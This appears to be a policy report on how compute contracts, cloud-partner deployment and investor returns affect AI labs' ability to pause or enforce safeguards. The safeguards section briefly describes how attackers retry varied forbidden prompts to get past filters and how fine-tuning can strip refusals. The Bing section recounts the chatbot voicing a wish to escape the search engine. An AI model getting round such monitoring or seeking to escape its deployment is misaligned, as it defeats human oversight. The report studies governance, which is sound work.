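Labs order compute early because large data centres take years to build. At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may not earn enough to pay if it orders too much. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. Planning this cautiously leaves some room for a safety delay as well as for weak sales. But Amodei was speaking before Anthropic signed many of its largest contracts.

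Delaying long-term compute commitments is expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, about half of its total computing bill. It told investors that this capacity cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, Rijo reports.

Ordering capacity early had benefited Anthropic until then because, as Zinner notes, its revenue grew faster than the cost of that capacity. The same fixed costs would hurt the company if revenue fell.

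Anthropic has made long-term commitments to buy compute, but its customers have mostly made no similar commitments to Anthropic. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver to customers. That is less than a sixth of the $70.7 billion it must pay, almost all of it for computing, in the year after 30 September. Anthropic told investors that to meet these commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

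### How much Anthropic owes

Press reports have given very different totals for Anthropic's compute commitments, mainly because its October filing left the overall total blank and journalists added up different parts of it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, started with $417 billion of leases and added an estimate for Google's TPU chips that Anthropic will receive later. Kahn started with cloud purchases. The Information counted $517 billion in deals signed over 11 months, close to the $518 billion in a Reuters headline. Anthropic published its own total in November and raised it slightly eight days later.

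| Reported total | Date (2026) | What it covers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $417 billion | 26 October | Leases that start in 2026 and 2027 and last one to 20 years | Forlini |
| At least $475 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases, including the most that Anthropic could pay SpaceX | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | 26 October | The $417 billion of leases, plus TPU capacity for 2028–2031 | Forlini |
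| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | Cloud purchases and chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated | EconoTimes |
| $671.5 billion | 14 November | Signed computing contracts on a newsletter's list, at face value | AIStockWire |

The best figure for what Anthropic has signed is $900.9 billion, but it leaves out agreements without a fixed price. Anthropic expects those to cost another $150–175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

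About half of the $900.9 billion falls due after 2030. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the first year, an average of $5.9 billion a month, and $451.6 billion in total by the end of 2030. The average rises to about $9.8 billion a month between October 2027 and December 2030. Anthropic's computing cost about $3.3 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, so the company has committed to buy enough computing for a much larger business than it had when it went public.

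### When Anthropic can stop paying

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion regardless of how much capacity it uses. Sean calculates that this comes to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over each contract. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, which the contracts call a true-up. A pause would cost a lab less if the minimum applies to the whole contract, because the lab could use less for six months and catch up later. If the minimum applies to each year, the lab has to pay for capacity it didn't use.

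A lease gives the lab less room to adjust, because the lab must pay rent for particular chips or buildings however much it uses them. Anthropic is signing more leases under a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the sites and power and run the data centres. The programme includes the five-year, $125.2 billion chip lease with Broadcom. Forlini reports that Anthropic expects the programme to lower its costs over time and reduce its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it. But Anthropic also takes on more of the risk that it won't need the equipment.

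| Supplier | Commitment | End date | How Anthropic can get out | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it | Sean; Zinner |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it | Sean; Zinner |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Mid-2033 | As above, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered | Sean; Zinner |
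| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | Zinner |

A safety pause would not release Anthropic from its contracts with the three cloud companies. Late delivery might reduce its bill to Microsoft, which told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving behind schedule. But any reduction would cover only computing that Anthropic never received, so it could not hand back capacity that already works.

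Other contracts are less certain. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total came from agreements that one side could already end, or that depended on conditions such as a supplier securing financing, a site or regulatory approval. Only $4.3 billion of that fell within the first year, so these agreements made up about 6% of the first year's payments and about a quarter of later ones.

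The first-year figure probably understates Anthropic's freedom, because it seems too small to include the SpaceX rent of about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic could stop paying from the spring of 2027. Ending the SpaceX agreements would cut Anthropic's average monthly bill in the first year by more than half, but Anthropic would also lose capacity that it might struggle to replace.

### What OpenAI has promised

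OpenAI's compute figures mix spending forecasts with totals of signed contracts. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute. In March, it estimated its commitments at roughly $665 billion through 2030, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks* (2026). In July, the spending forecast reportedly rose to $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). The latest known forecast is $856 billion, from a company presentation that same month, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

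The contracts that outsiders can identify add up to less. In November Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, estimated that they would cost OpenAI $614 billion through 2030 if every project went ahead on time (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). AIStockWire's figure of $730.4 billion is higher, probably because it includes payments after 2030. Moerdler expects OpenAI's annual spending to peak in 2031, at $184 billion.

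OpenAI's forecast is $242 billion above Moerdler's estimate. Unless OpenAI has signed undisclosed contracts, it could still drop that part of its plans without breaking a promise.

Much less is known about whether OpenAI can cancel its contracts. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of the contracts' value. The largest are with Oracle (about $300 billion), Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($138 billion), and they typically last five to eight years. OpenAI will owe most of the money in stages as data centres open, so construction delays would postpone its bills. Its contract with CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, is worth up to $22.4 billion, but CoreWeave isn't guaranteed that amount. Moerdler listed cancelled projects among the things that could reduce OpenAI's spending, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has a right to cancel them.

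### What a six-month delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic holds back a new model for six months because its safety test results are worrying, and loses 25% of its revenue over that period as a result. At the third-quarter level of $17.0 billion, it would normally earn $33.9 billion in six months, so the delay would cost it about $8.5 billion.

Anthropic still has to pay an average of $5.9 billion a month for the commitments it has signed. Its other costs, excluding the $2.0 billion of non-cash charges that Rijo reports, were about $1.9 billion a month in the third quarter. At that level of revenue and spending, it would use about $2.1 billion of cash a month even without a delay.

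Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $117 billion in November. The table compares Anthropic with an imaginary lab that has the same revenue and bills but only $15 billion in the bank. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Lab | Cash at the start | Cash after six months without a delay | Cash after a six-month delay |
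| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 249 | 236 | 228 |
| A lab with little cash | 15 | 2 | −6 |

Anthropic could easily afford the delay, since the lost revenue equals about six weeks of payments on its commitments. The other lab would run out of money in the fifth month and would then have to raise more, persuade suppliers to wait, or release the model. This is a liquidity problem, because the lab might be very valuable in the long run and still be unable to pay next month's bill. Its suppliers and investors would also have the most influence over it then, as Aghion and Bolton's model predicts.

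OpenAI's position is harder to judge. It expects to burn $278 billion in cash through 2030, even though it also expects revenue to grow about tenfold (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*). If the forecast covers 2026 to 2030, the average is $4.6 billion a month, about twice the amount in the example. OpenAI can afford this as long as investors keep supplying money. If a delay made them hesitate, the loss of funding could hurt OpenAI more than the lost sales.

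### When lost growth matters more than cash

If Anthropic paid everything due on its existing commitments, and its revenue and other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, it would run out of cash in late 2030. An $8.5 billion loss would move that date about six weeks earlier.

But Anthropic plans to grow, and a delay that slowed its growth could cost far more. Suppose revenue would otherwise grow by 10% a quarter, well below the 47% of the third quarter. Suppose also that the delay drives away no existing customers but stops growth for two quarters, after which growth resumes at 10%. Revenue would then stay six months behind for as long as the growth lasted. By the end of 2030, Anthropic would have earned about $130 billion less than without the delay, roughly 15 times the loss in the first example.

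Even then, Anthropic could probably pay. It would still earn about $627 billion by the end of 2030, while its existing commitments and its other costs, if they stayed at their current level, would total $548 billion. It would need to spend more to serve so many customers, but it could reduce new orders if demand was lower than expected. So for Anthropic, the main pressure against a delay would be the growth it might lose. Its bills would become the main problem only if revenue fell a long way or it had spent most of its cash.

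The $130 billion figure depends heavily on whether customers return. A business that switches to OpenAI for six months may come back when Anthropic releases a better model, and that would close the gap. It is less likely to return if it has rebuilt its software around OpenAI's model.

### Do fixed bills make pausing harder?

A lab that pays only for the computing it uses can save money during a delay. In the third quarter, computing cost Anthropic about 58 cents for every dollar of revenue. If that cost could have fallen in line with revenue, a delay that lost $8.5 billion of revenue would have saved about $4.9 billion on computing, for a net cost of $3.6 billion. With fixed payments, Anthropic would have saved nothing and lost the full $8.5 billion, so on these assumptions the commitments more than double the cost of the delay. The true effect is smaller, because Anthropic also uses computing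 for research, which wouldn't shrink when customers bought less.

A long-term compute commitment constrains a lab because pausing no longer saves the committed money, and because an unpaid bill can bankrupt a lab that has run out of cash. If Anthropic must pay Amazon $11 billion next year whatever it does, neither pausing nor releasing a model early would reduce that bill. The amount of capacity a lab chooses before signing also matters. A lab that orders enough for very fast growth has to keep growing fast to make good use of it, so a long pause would disrupt many more of its plans.

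If the lab delays a model, it could also use the chips reserved for it to run older models, or to test the new one and work on making it safer. This capacity is valuable in a shortage. If the delay freed enough of Anthropic's long-term capacity to replace its short-term rentals, Anthropic could save up to $5 billion a quarter at the third-quarter rate. Over six months, that would exceed the $8.5 billion in lost sales. This is the most favourable case, since the freed chips might be the wrong kind or become available at the wrong time, and demand for older models might use just as much capacity.

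Suppliers might also agree to wait for their money, since Amazon, Broadcom and SpaceX all depend on Anthropic's orders and would gain nothing from bankrupting it. But they would probably want something in return, such as a longer contract or more shares, and a lab that needs this favour gives them an opening to ask about release dates too.

Moerdler sees limited short-term risk for the large cloud companies and more for specialised suppliers that rely on expensive borrowing and need to keep their chips rented. Such a supplier may badly want to keep a lab as a customer but have little room to be generous, because it must make its own loan payments.

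The right to end a contract for breach helps least, because it applies only when the supplier fails to perform, which is unrelated to a safety problem in the lab's model. If the supplier happened to be in breach during a pause, the lab could threaten to leave to negotiate a smaller bill, but it could not plan on this.

A pause would cost each lab less if the whole industry paused together. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone and wanted the rest of the industry to slow down too. If every leading lab paused, customers would have nowhere better to go, so each lab would lose less growth. The labs would still owe their suppliers, but the suppliers would have more reason to accept smaller payments, because they would struggle to find other tenants when every lab needed less computing at once.

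### Effects on prices and releases

The clearest sign that compute commitments affect a lab's behaviour is that Anthropic increasingly offers business customers lower rates if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments that they cannot cancel. Kahn presents this as a response to Anthropic having fixed computing bills while its customers are free to leave. This is plausible, because such contracts pass part of Anthropic's risk to its customers. But companies in many industries offer discounts for long contracts, so Anthropic might have done the same with smaller compute commitments.

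There is less evidence about safety decisions, but one case suggests that a lab with large compute commitments can still delay some training. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new frontier model for more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic also warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth.

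Postponing a training run is easier than holding back a finished model, because the lab can use the chips for something else in the meantime and does not yet have a product that customers are waiting to buy. A month is also short compared with the six in the example. The case is good evidence that Anthropic will accept some delay for security, but weak evidence of what it would do if the delay cost billions of dollars in sales.

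Anthropic may soon face a harder decision. In its November filing, it told investors that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Reaching that threshold would trigger extra safety rules, according to Rijo. If those rules required a long delay, Anthropic would have to weigh the delay while owing $70.7 billion within the year, though it would have more than enough cash to pay.

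## What happens to a lab's safeguards when a partner deploys its models?

A lab still has to stop people from misusing a model after releasing it. When Amazon, Google or Microsoft sells the model, the partner may take over some of that work. Anthropic runs its Claude models itself when Microsoft sells them, but it cannot read what customers type when Amazon sells them.

### The layers of protection

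A lab trains a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on making a biological weapon. This behavior is part of the model, so a partner that deploys the model gets it too. Filters are separate programs that check each prompt and answer and can block either.

The safeguards added to a model can affect how widely a lab releases it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, mainly against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic released version 5 of both in June 2026, making Fable generally available and limiting Mythos to approved partners, according to its *Covered Models*.

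Abuse monitoring compares many requests over time. An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, and a spying campaign can spread its requests over many sessions. A filter that checks one message at a time may miss both, so someone has to store the prompts and answers long enough to compare them.

A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a model. The company that controls their accounts can ban those who break it.

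### Who runs each layer

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells models from several developers through its Amazon Bedrock service. Developers cannot access the accounts in which AWS runs their models, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic requires human review for Fable, and AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS staff do this review and do not share customers' text with Anthropic. An AWS security guide says that AWS may check customers' use against its own rules or the developer's, and that customers can add their own filters.

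Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for Fable and Mythos and keeps them for up to 30 days. Google and the model's developer both scan the logs with automated tools, and Google employees may read what the tools flag. Anthropic's commercial terms govern what customers may do.

Microsoft sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a catalogue called Foundry, under nearly opposite arrangements. Microsoft says it filters OpenAI's models in real time and has staff look for violations of its own Code of Conduct. Eligible customers can ask Microsoft to turn off human review, though it warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. When Microsoft made the Claude models generally available, it told customers that Anthropic operates the service and processes the data. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported that automated safeguards can send flagged text to Anthropic's trust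 and safety team.

The lab trains the model in every case. The table shows who runs the other layers.

| Sales channel | Filters | Automated monitoring | Human review | Usage rules | Who can cut off a customer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable, from Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable, on Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic supplies them; customers can add more | AWS | AWS | Anthropic's and AWS's | AWS | AWS; AWS |
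| Claude Fable, on Google Cloud | Anthropic supplies them | Google and Anthropic | Google | Anthropic's | Google | Google Cloud |
| Claude Fable, in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Microsoft; InfoQ |
| OpenAI's models, in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft, unless an eligible customer opts out | Microsoft's | Microsoft | Microsoft; Microsoft |

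A few entries are inferences. Fable without its added safeguards would be Mythos, so a cloud that sells Fable must be using the safeguards Anthropic supplies. The entries on who can cut off a customer are mostly inferred from who runs the service.

The companies' documents describe procedures but not how well they work. Anthropic's reviewers probably know Claude's weaknesses better than Amazon's do, but Amazon can see, for example, whether a suspicious customer is also renting servers to launch an attack, which Anthropic can't. Anthropic's larger loss is probably the chance to learn from misuse on Bedrock. If someone finds a new way around Fable's safeguards there, Anthropic may not hear of it in time to protect customers elsewhere. An attacker banned by one company can also open an account with another unless the companies share what they know.

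A lab may also need a partner's help to withdraw a model. InfoQ (2026) reported that AWS told customers on 12 June 2026 that Anthropic had asked it to revoke everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive. AWS has since made Fable 5 available again. Amazon had good legal reasons to cooperate, but it might be slower to agree if Anthropic alone had decided that a popular model was too dangerous to keep selling.

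### GPT-4 in Bing

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that decided when a model was safe to release. In a 2023 document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft said the two companies had set up the board's review process in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and any model above them needed a review before its first release. Teams from both companies prepared the evidence, including the results of attempts to make the model misbehave.

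In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times article, republished by the NZ Herald. Some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

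Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. But Microsoft later reversed its denial, according to a letter to Sam Altman from two members of the US Congress (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

OpenAI's directors apparently did not hear about the test from Altman. According to a 2026 New Yorker article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. An employee took one director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

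*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. According to the summary, Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the joint board had approved only one.

Microsoft's reversal makes it fairly certain that the test took place without the required approval. The claim that the safety board then did nothing is weaker, because its source, Kokotajlo, was reporting what others had told him. The board might have looked at the test and decided that it was harmless. None of these accounts describes a threat by Microsoft or a fear at OpenAI of offending its main backer. The case therefore shows that a partner bypassed a safeguard, but not that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft was the reason Microsoft faced no consequences.

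Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and within days its chatbot produced messages in which it called itself Sydney, expressed a wish to escape the search engine and declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. Fortune (2023) found that users in India appeared to have seen similar behaviour months earlier, so a proper review of the Indian test might have caught the problem before the launch.

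OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers before Bing Chat's launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been using it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft had released OpenAI's best model to the public before OpenAI did, apparently despite OpenAI's doubts.

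Microsoft told the British government that its staff and OpenAI's had tried extensively to make the model misbehave, and that it had tested the chatbot as a product before the limited preview. But the chatbot's strange answers tended to come late in long conversations, so Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*.

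By late 2023, Microsoft said it ran a second safety review alone, after the joint board's. That review covered the finished product, where problems like those in Bing's long conversations are easier to find. It gave OpenAI no more power to stop a release. Warren and Trahan asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its own process since the Indian test, and who could veto a release.

### Monitoring against privacy

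Many businesses do not want anyone to keep what they send to a model. Banks, hospitals and law firms handle information that the law or their contracts forbid them to share, so labs and clouds offer them "zero data retention", under which nobody stores their prompts or the model's answers. This removes much of the evidence needed to monitor for abuse.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping the model's prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform to support monitoring. This included customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic promised that its staff could read them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged possible harm, and that a tamper-proof log would record each access. The terms for older Claude models did not change.

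At first, customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock had to agree to let AWS share their data with Anthropic, a large change for a service that had promised never to do so. InfoQ reported that AWS advised customers to use Fable in separate projects and keep their other work under zero retention. It also warned that existing security alerts would not detect the change unless customers adjusted them.

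Microsoft was among the companies that hesitated, limiting its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the new data retention policy, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, which relays reports by Reuters and The Verge. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who works with a large Dutch bank and wrote that the bank did not allow Claude through Foundry because Anthropic, not Microsoft, processed the data there. This is only one anonymous report, but it illustrates a trade-off, because the cloud that leaves Anthropic most in charge of its safeguards can be the hardest for a bank to accept.

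The cloud providers then adopted different rules. AWS now reviews Fable's prompts and answers itself, keeps them within AWS for up to 30 days and no longer shares them with Anthropic. Customers who turned on sharing in June don't need to change the setting. It still gives them access to Fable, but AWS now treats it as permission to store and review the data itself. In Microsoft's Foundry, a company with zero data retention must set up a separate Azure subscription to use Fable.

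Google's and Anthropic's descriptions of Google Cloud do not quite match. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs without moving them out of it. Google's description names only the first version of Fable, so it may be out of date.

In September, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement, an unpopular safeguard that it had kept for about three months at some cost in sales. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to objections from large customers and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. Mowshowitz counts the requirement among the reasons Anthropic struggled against competitors in the third quarter.

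Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer store the logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the logs for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons, but they send any warning to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to see it. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company designed the system with more than 100 customers and all three cloud providers.

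This should work well when a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop the misuse. It works badly if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the culprit. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which lowers that risk. An attacker who uses stolen accounts from several companies may also become harder to notice, because each company would hold only part of the evidence.

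Anthropic also gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, which relaxed the old safeguard for them before the new one was available. The pressure seems to have come mainly from customers rather than Amazon or Google, although cloud providers also benefit when they can promise more privacy.

### Whose rules apply

Anthropic's usage rules largely apply to Claude whichever cloud it runs on. Microsoft says customers who use Claude in Foundry agree to Anthropic's terms. Some customers can get looser limits, but on Google Cloud they must accept closer monitoring in return. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is for vetted security work, and Google logs everything its members send to recent Opus and Sonnet models under the programme. Google does not apply this logging rule to other users of the same models.

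When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, Microsoft's usage rules apply, which has mattered most for military customers. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned all "military and warfare" uses. While that ban was in force, Microsoft offered the same models to US government agencies, including the Defense Department, under its own terms, which had no such ban. OpenAI then replaced its ban with narrower ones, including one on developing weapons.

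The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had sharply increased its use of AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI through Azure after October 2023. OpenAI responded that it had no partnership with Israel's military. Both statements could be true, because the military's contract was with Microsoft.

Microsoft also decided when to enforce its rules. In September 2025, it cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. A cloud company that promises not to read customers' data may therefore learn of violations through press reports.

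Since 2024, Anthropic has allowed exceptions to its rules for selected government agencies, for instance to let them analyse foreign intelligence. In November 2024, it announced with Amazon and the defence software company Palantir that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude on classified systems. A lab's ordinary monitoring staff cannot freely inspect such systems, so the lab must rely more on the model's training and on the contract. This helps explain why Anthropic was willing to fight the Pentagon over the wording of its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

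### What a partner can do with the weights

A partner that holds a model's weights can run the model on its own machines without the lab's filters. The lab receives no logs from those machines and cannot ban users. The refusals that the lab trained into the model remain at first, but the partner can train the model further, which can weaken them, sometimes with a small number of examples. If the lab later finds a dangerous flaw, it has to ask the partner to stop using its copy.

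Microsoft's licence gives it this kind of access to OpenAI's models through 2032, subject to safety guardrails that haven't been publicly defined. In 2023, Microsoft let only a few of its teams see OpenAI's code and weights, according to the Wall Street Journal report, which Lokmat Times also relays. That restriction protects against theft and careless use by most employees, but not against a decision by Microsoft's management.

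AWS also has a copy of Claude because it runs the model on Bedrock. Its permission to use that copy is probably much narrower than Microsoft's, since it sells Claude under Anthropic's name and conditions. But every additional copy gives thieves another target, and the risk of theft has already led Anthropic to delay a training run.

### When the partner is stricter

A partner can also add safeguards that the lab did not provide. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model in 2023, so anyone who downloaded them could run the model without a filter. Microsoft turned on its own filter by default for customers who used Llama 2 on its cloud. It offers a similar filter for other developers' models that it hosts, and says it does not share prompts with those developers.

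Google monitors some competitors' models more closely than most of its own. It logs every prompt and answer for Fable and for OpenAI's GPT Astra, unless the developer has approved an exemption. For most of its Gemini models, it logs prompts only when a classifier finds something suspicious, and by default it exempts customers with a master agreement. Google deserves only part of the credit for the stricter treatment of Fable, because Anthropic demanded it.

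Partners also have commercial reasons to be careful. A cloud company sells to banks and governments that could move all their business elsewhere after a scandal, so it could lose more revenue from a badly behaved model than the model brings in. Microsoft's five-turn limit made Bing less useful, but it ended the embarrassment of Bing's declarations of love. A partner is likely to act most firmly on problems like this, which its customers can see. If a customer quietly uses a model to plan an attack, the partner may face no embarrassment until it is too late to prevent the attack.

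### Who answers for an incident

Suppose a criminal group uses Fable to break into a hospital's computers. If the group bought access through Foundry, Anthropic ran the model and handled the data, so Anthropic would have most of the evidence. If it used Bedrock, AWS would have the logs and the customer's billing details. The hospital has no contract with Anthropic or the cloud provider, so its chance of compensation would depend on national liability law. Those two companies may have agreed privately on how to divide any costs.

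The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. Anthropic is almost certainly the provider of Claude, whichever cloud company offers it. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

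Under the EU AI Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's model has separate duties as the provider of that product. If Microsoft launched the new Bing in Europe today, OpenAI would be responsible for GPT-4 and Microsoft for the chatbot. Microsoft could also become responsible for the model if it changed GPT-4 enough. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used to train the original model, but a partner could remove a model's refusals with far less. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the limits on military customers' use come mainly from contracts and other laws.

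The Act is awkward to apply to Bedrock because Anthropic has to report serious incidents involving Fable, but AWS's staff review the evidence and do not share customers' text with Anthropic. AWS could still tell Anthropic that an incident had occurred without sharing the text. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer may hold the logs and receive the warning, so Anthropic might first learn the details of an incident from the customer.

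## Do investors' expected returns push labs to weaken or postpone safety measures?

An extra month of testing loses a lab sales and hurts its shareholders, who bought at a price that only years of fast growth can justify. No public document shows an investor telling a frontier lab to shorten a safety test. But investors did make billions of dollars in funding for OpenAI conditional on a restructuring that ended its cap on their returns.

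### How a valuation becomes a growth target

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its last private funding round. If they want to earn 20% a year, which is ambitious for a company of that size, Anthropic would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion after five years, or 2.49 times as much. It would have to be worth even more if it issues new shares, as it did in November 2026, because the earlier investors then own a smaller part of the company.

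The revenue needed to support that value depends on how much investors will pay per dollar of revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the $965 billion valuation at 20.5 times the $47 billion of annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in May. Investors usually pay a lower multiple once a company's growth slows, so revenue then has to grow faster than the share price. The table shows the revenue that a $2.4 trillion value would require.

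| Company value as a multiple of revenue, in year five | Annual revenue needed | Average growth per year from $47 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20.5 | $117 billion | 20% |
| 10 | $240 billion | 39% |
| 5 | $480 billion | 59% |

Anthropic's sales reached an annual rate of $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, well ahead of any of these paths. That gives it some room for a delay.

If a safety delay pushes the whole path back by six months, the $2.4 trillion arrives after five and a half years. To an investor who wants 20% a year, it is then worth $881 billion today instead of $965 billion, a loss of $84 billion, or 8.7%. An investor who wants 10% a year would lose only 4.7%, and one who wants 30% would lose 12.3%. So the same delay takes away a larger share of present value when investors expect higher returns, even if the lab's bills stay the same.

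The true loss could be far smaller, at less than 1% of Anthropic's value, if customers came back after the delay and the company lost only the $8.5 billion of sales in the earlier six-month example. It could be larger if a rival took those customers permanently. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) recommends that boards ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. On the assumptions above, 90 days would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $42 billion.

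### When a delay pays for itself

Even an investor who cares only about money should accept some delays. If an accident would destroy the company, a delay that costs 8.7% of its value is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that accident by at least 8.7 percentage points. If the delay costs only $8.5 billion, a reduction of 0.9 points is enough.

Some analysts treat safety as a financial matter. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects a safety failure to hurt shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and lost trust among business customers. It also tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic can earn from its best models.

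But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose an accident would destroy Anthropic and cost outsiders $5 trillion. Shareholders would still accept a delay costing $84 billion only if it cut the risk of an accident by at least 8.7 percentage points, while someone who counted only the harm to outsiders would accept it for a 1.7-point cut. If the reduction fell between those two figures, the public would want the delay and investors would oppose it. Insurance may not resolve this conflict. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

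### Employees as investors

Outside shareholders have few ways to punish Anthropic for a delay. The company has plenty of cash, and its founders control the general vote, so an unhappy fund can sell its shares but cannot replace the managers. Shareholders can still make the managers' lives unpleasant. In *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, the news outlet SAN expects "brutal" earnings calls if OpenAI releases a stronger model first and analysts decide that Anthropic is too slow and too safe.

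Anthropic's staff may matter more than its investors. They hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). An 8.7% fall in the share price would cost the 5,300 employees about $20 billion, or an average of $3.8 million each. Staff and founders can together override the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that they could do so in a dispute over a couple of months of extra testing. Investors who wanted the model released would then not need to press for it.

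Owning shares does not determine how employees behave. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some may already have more money than they could ever use.

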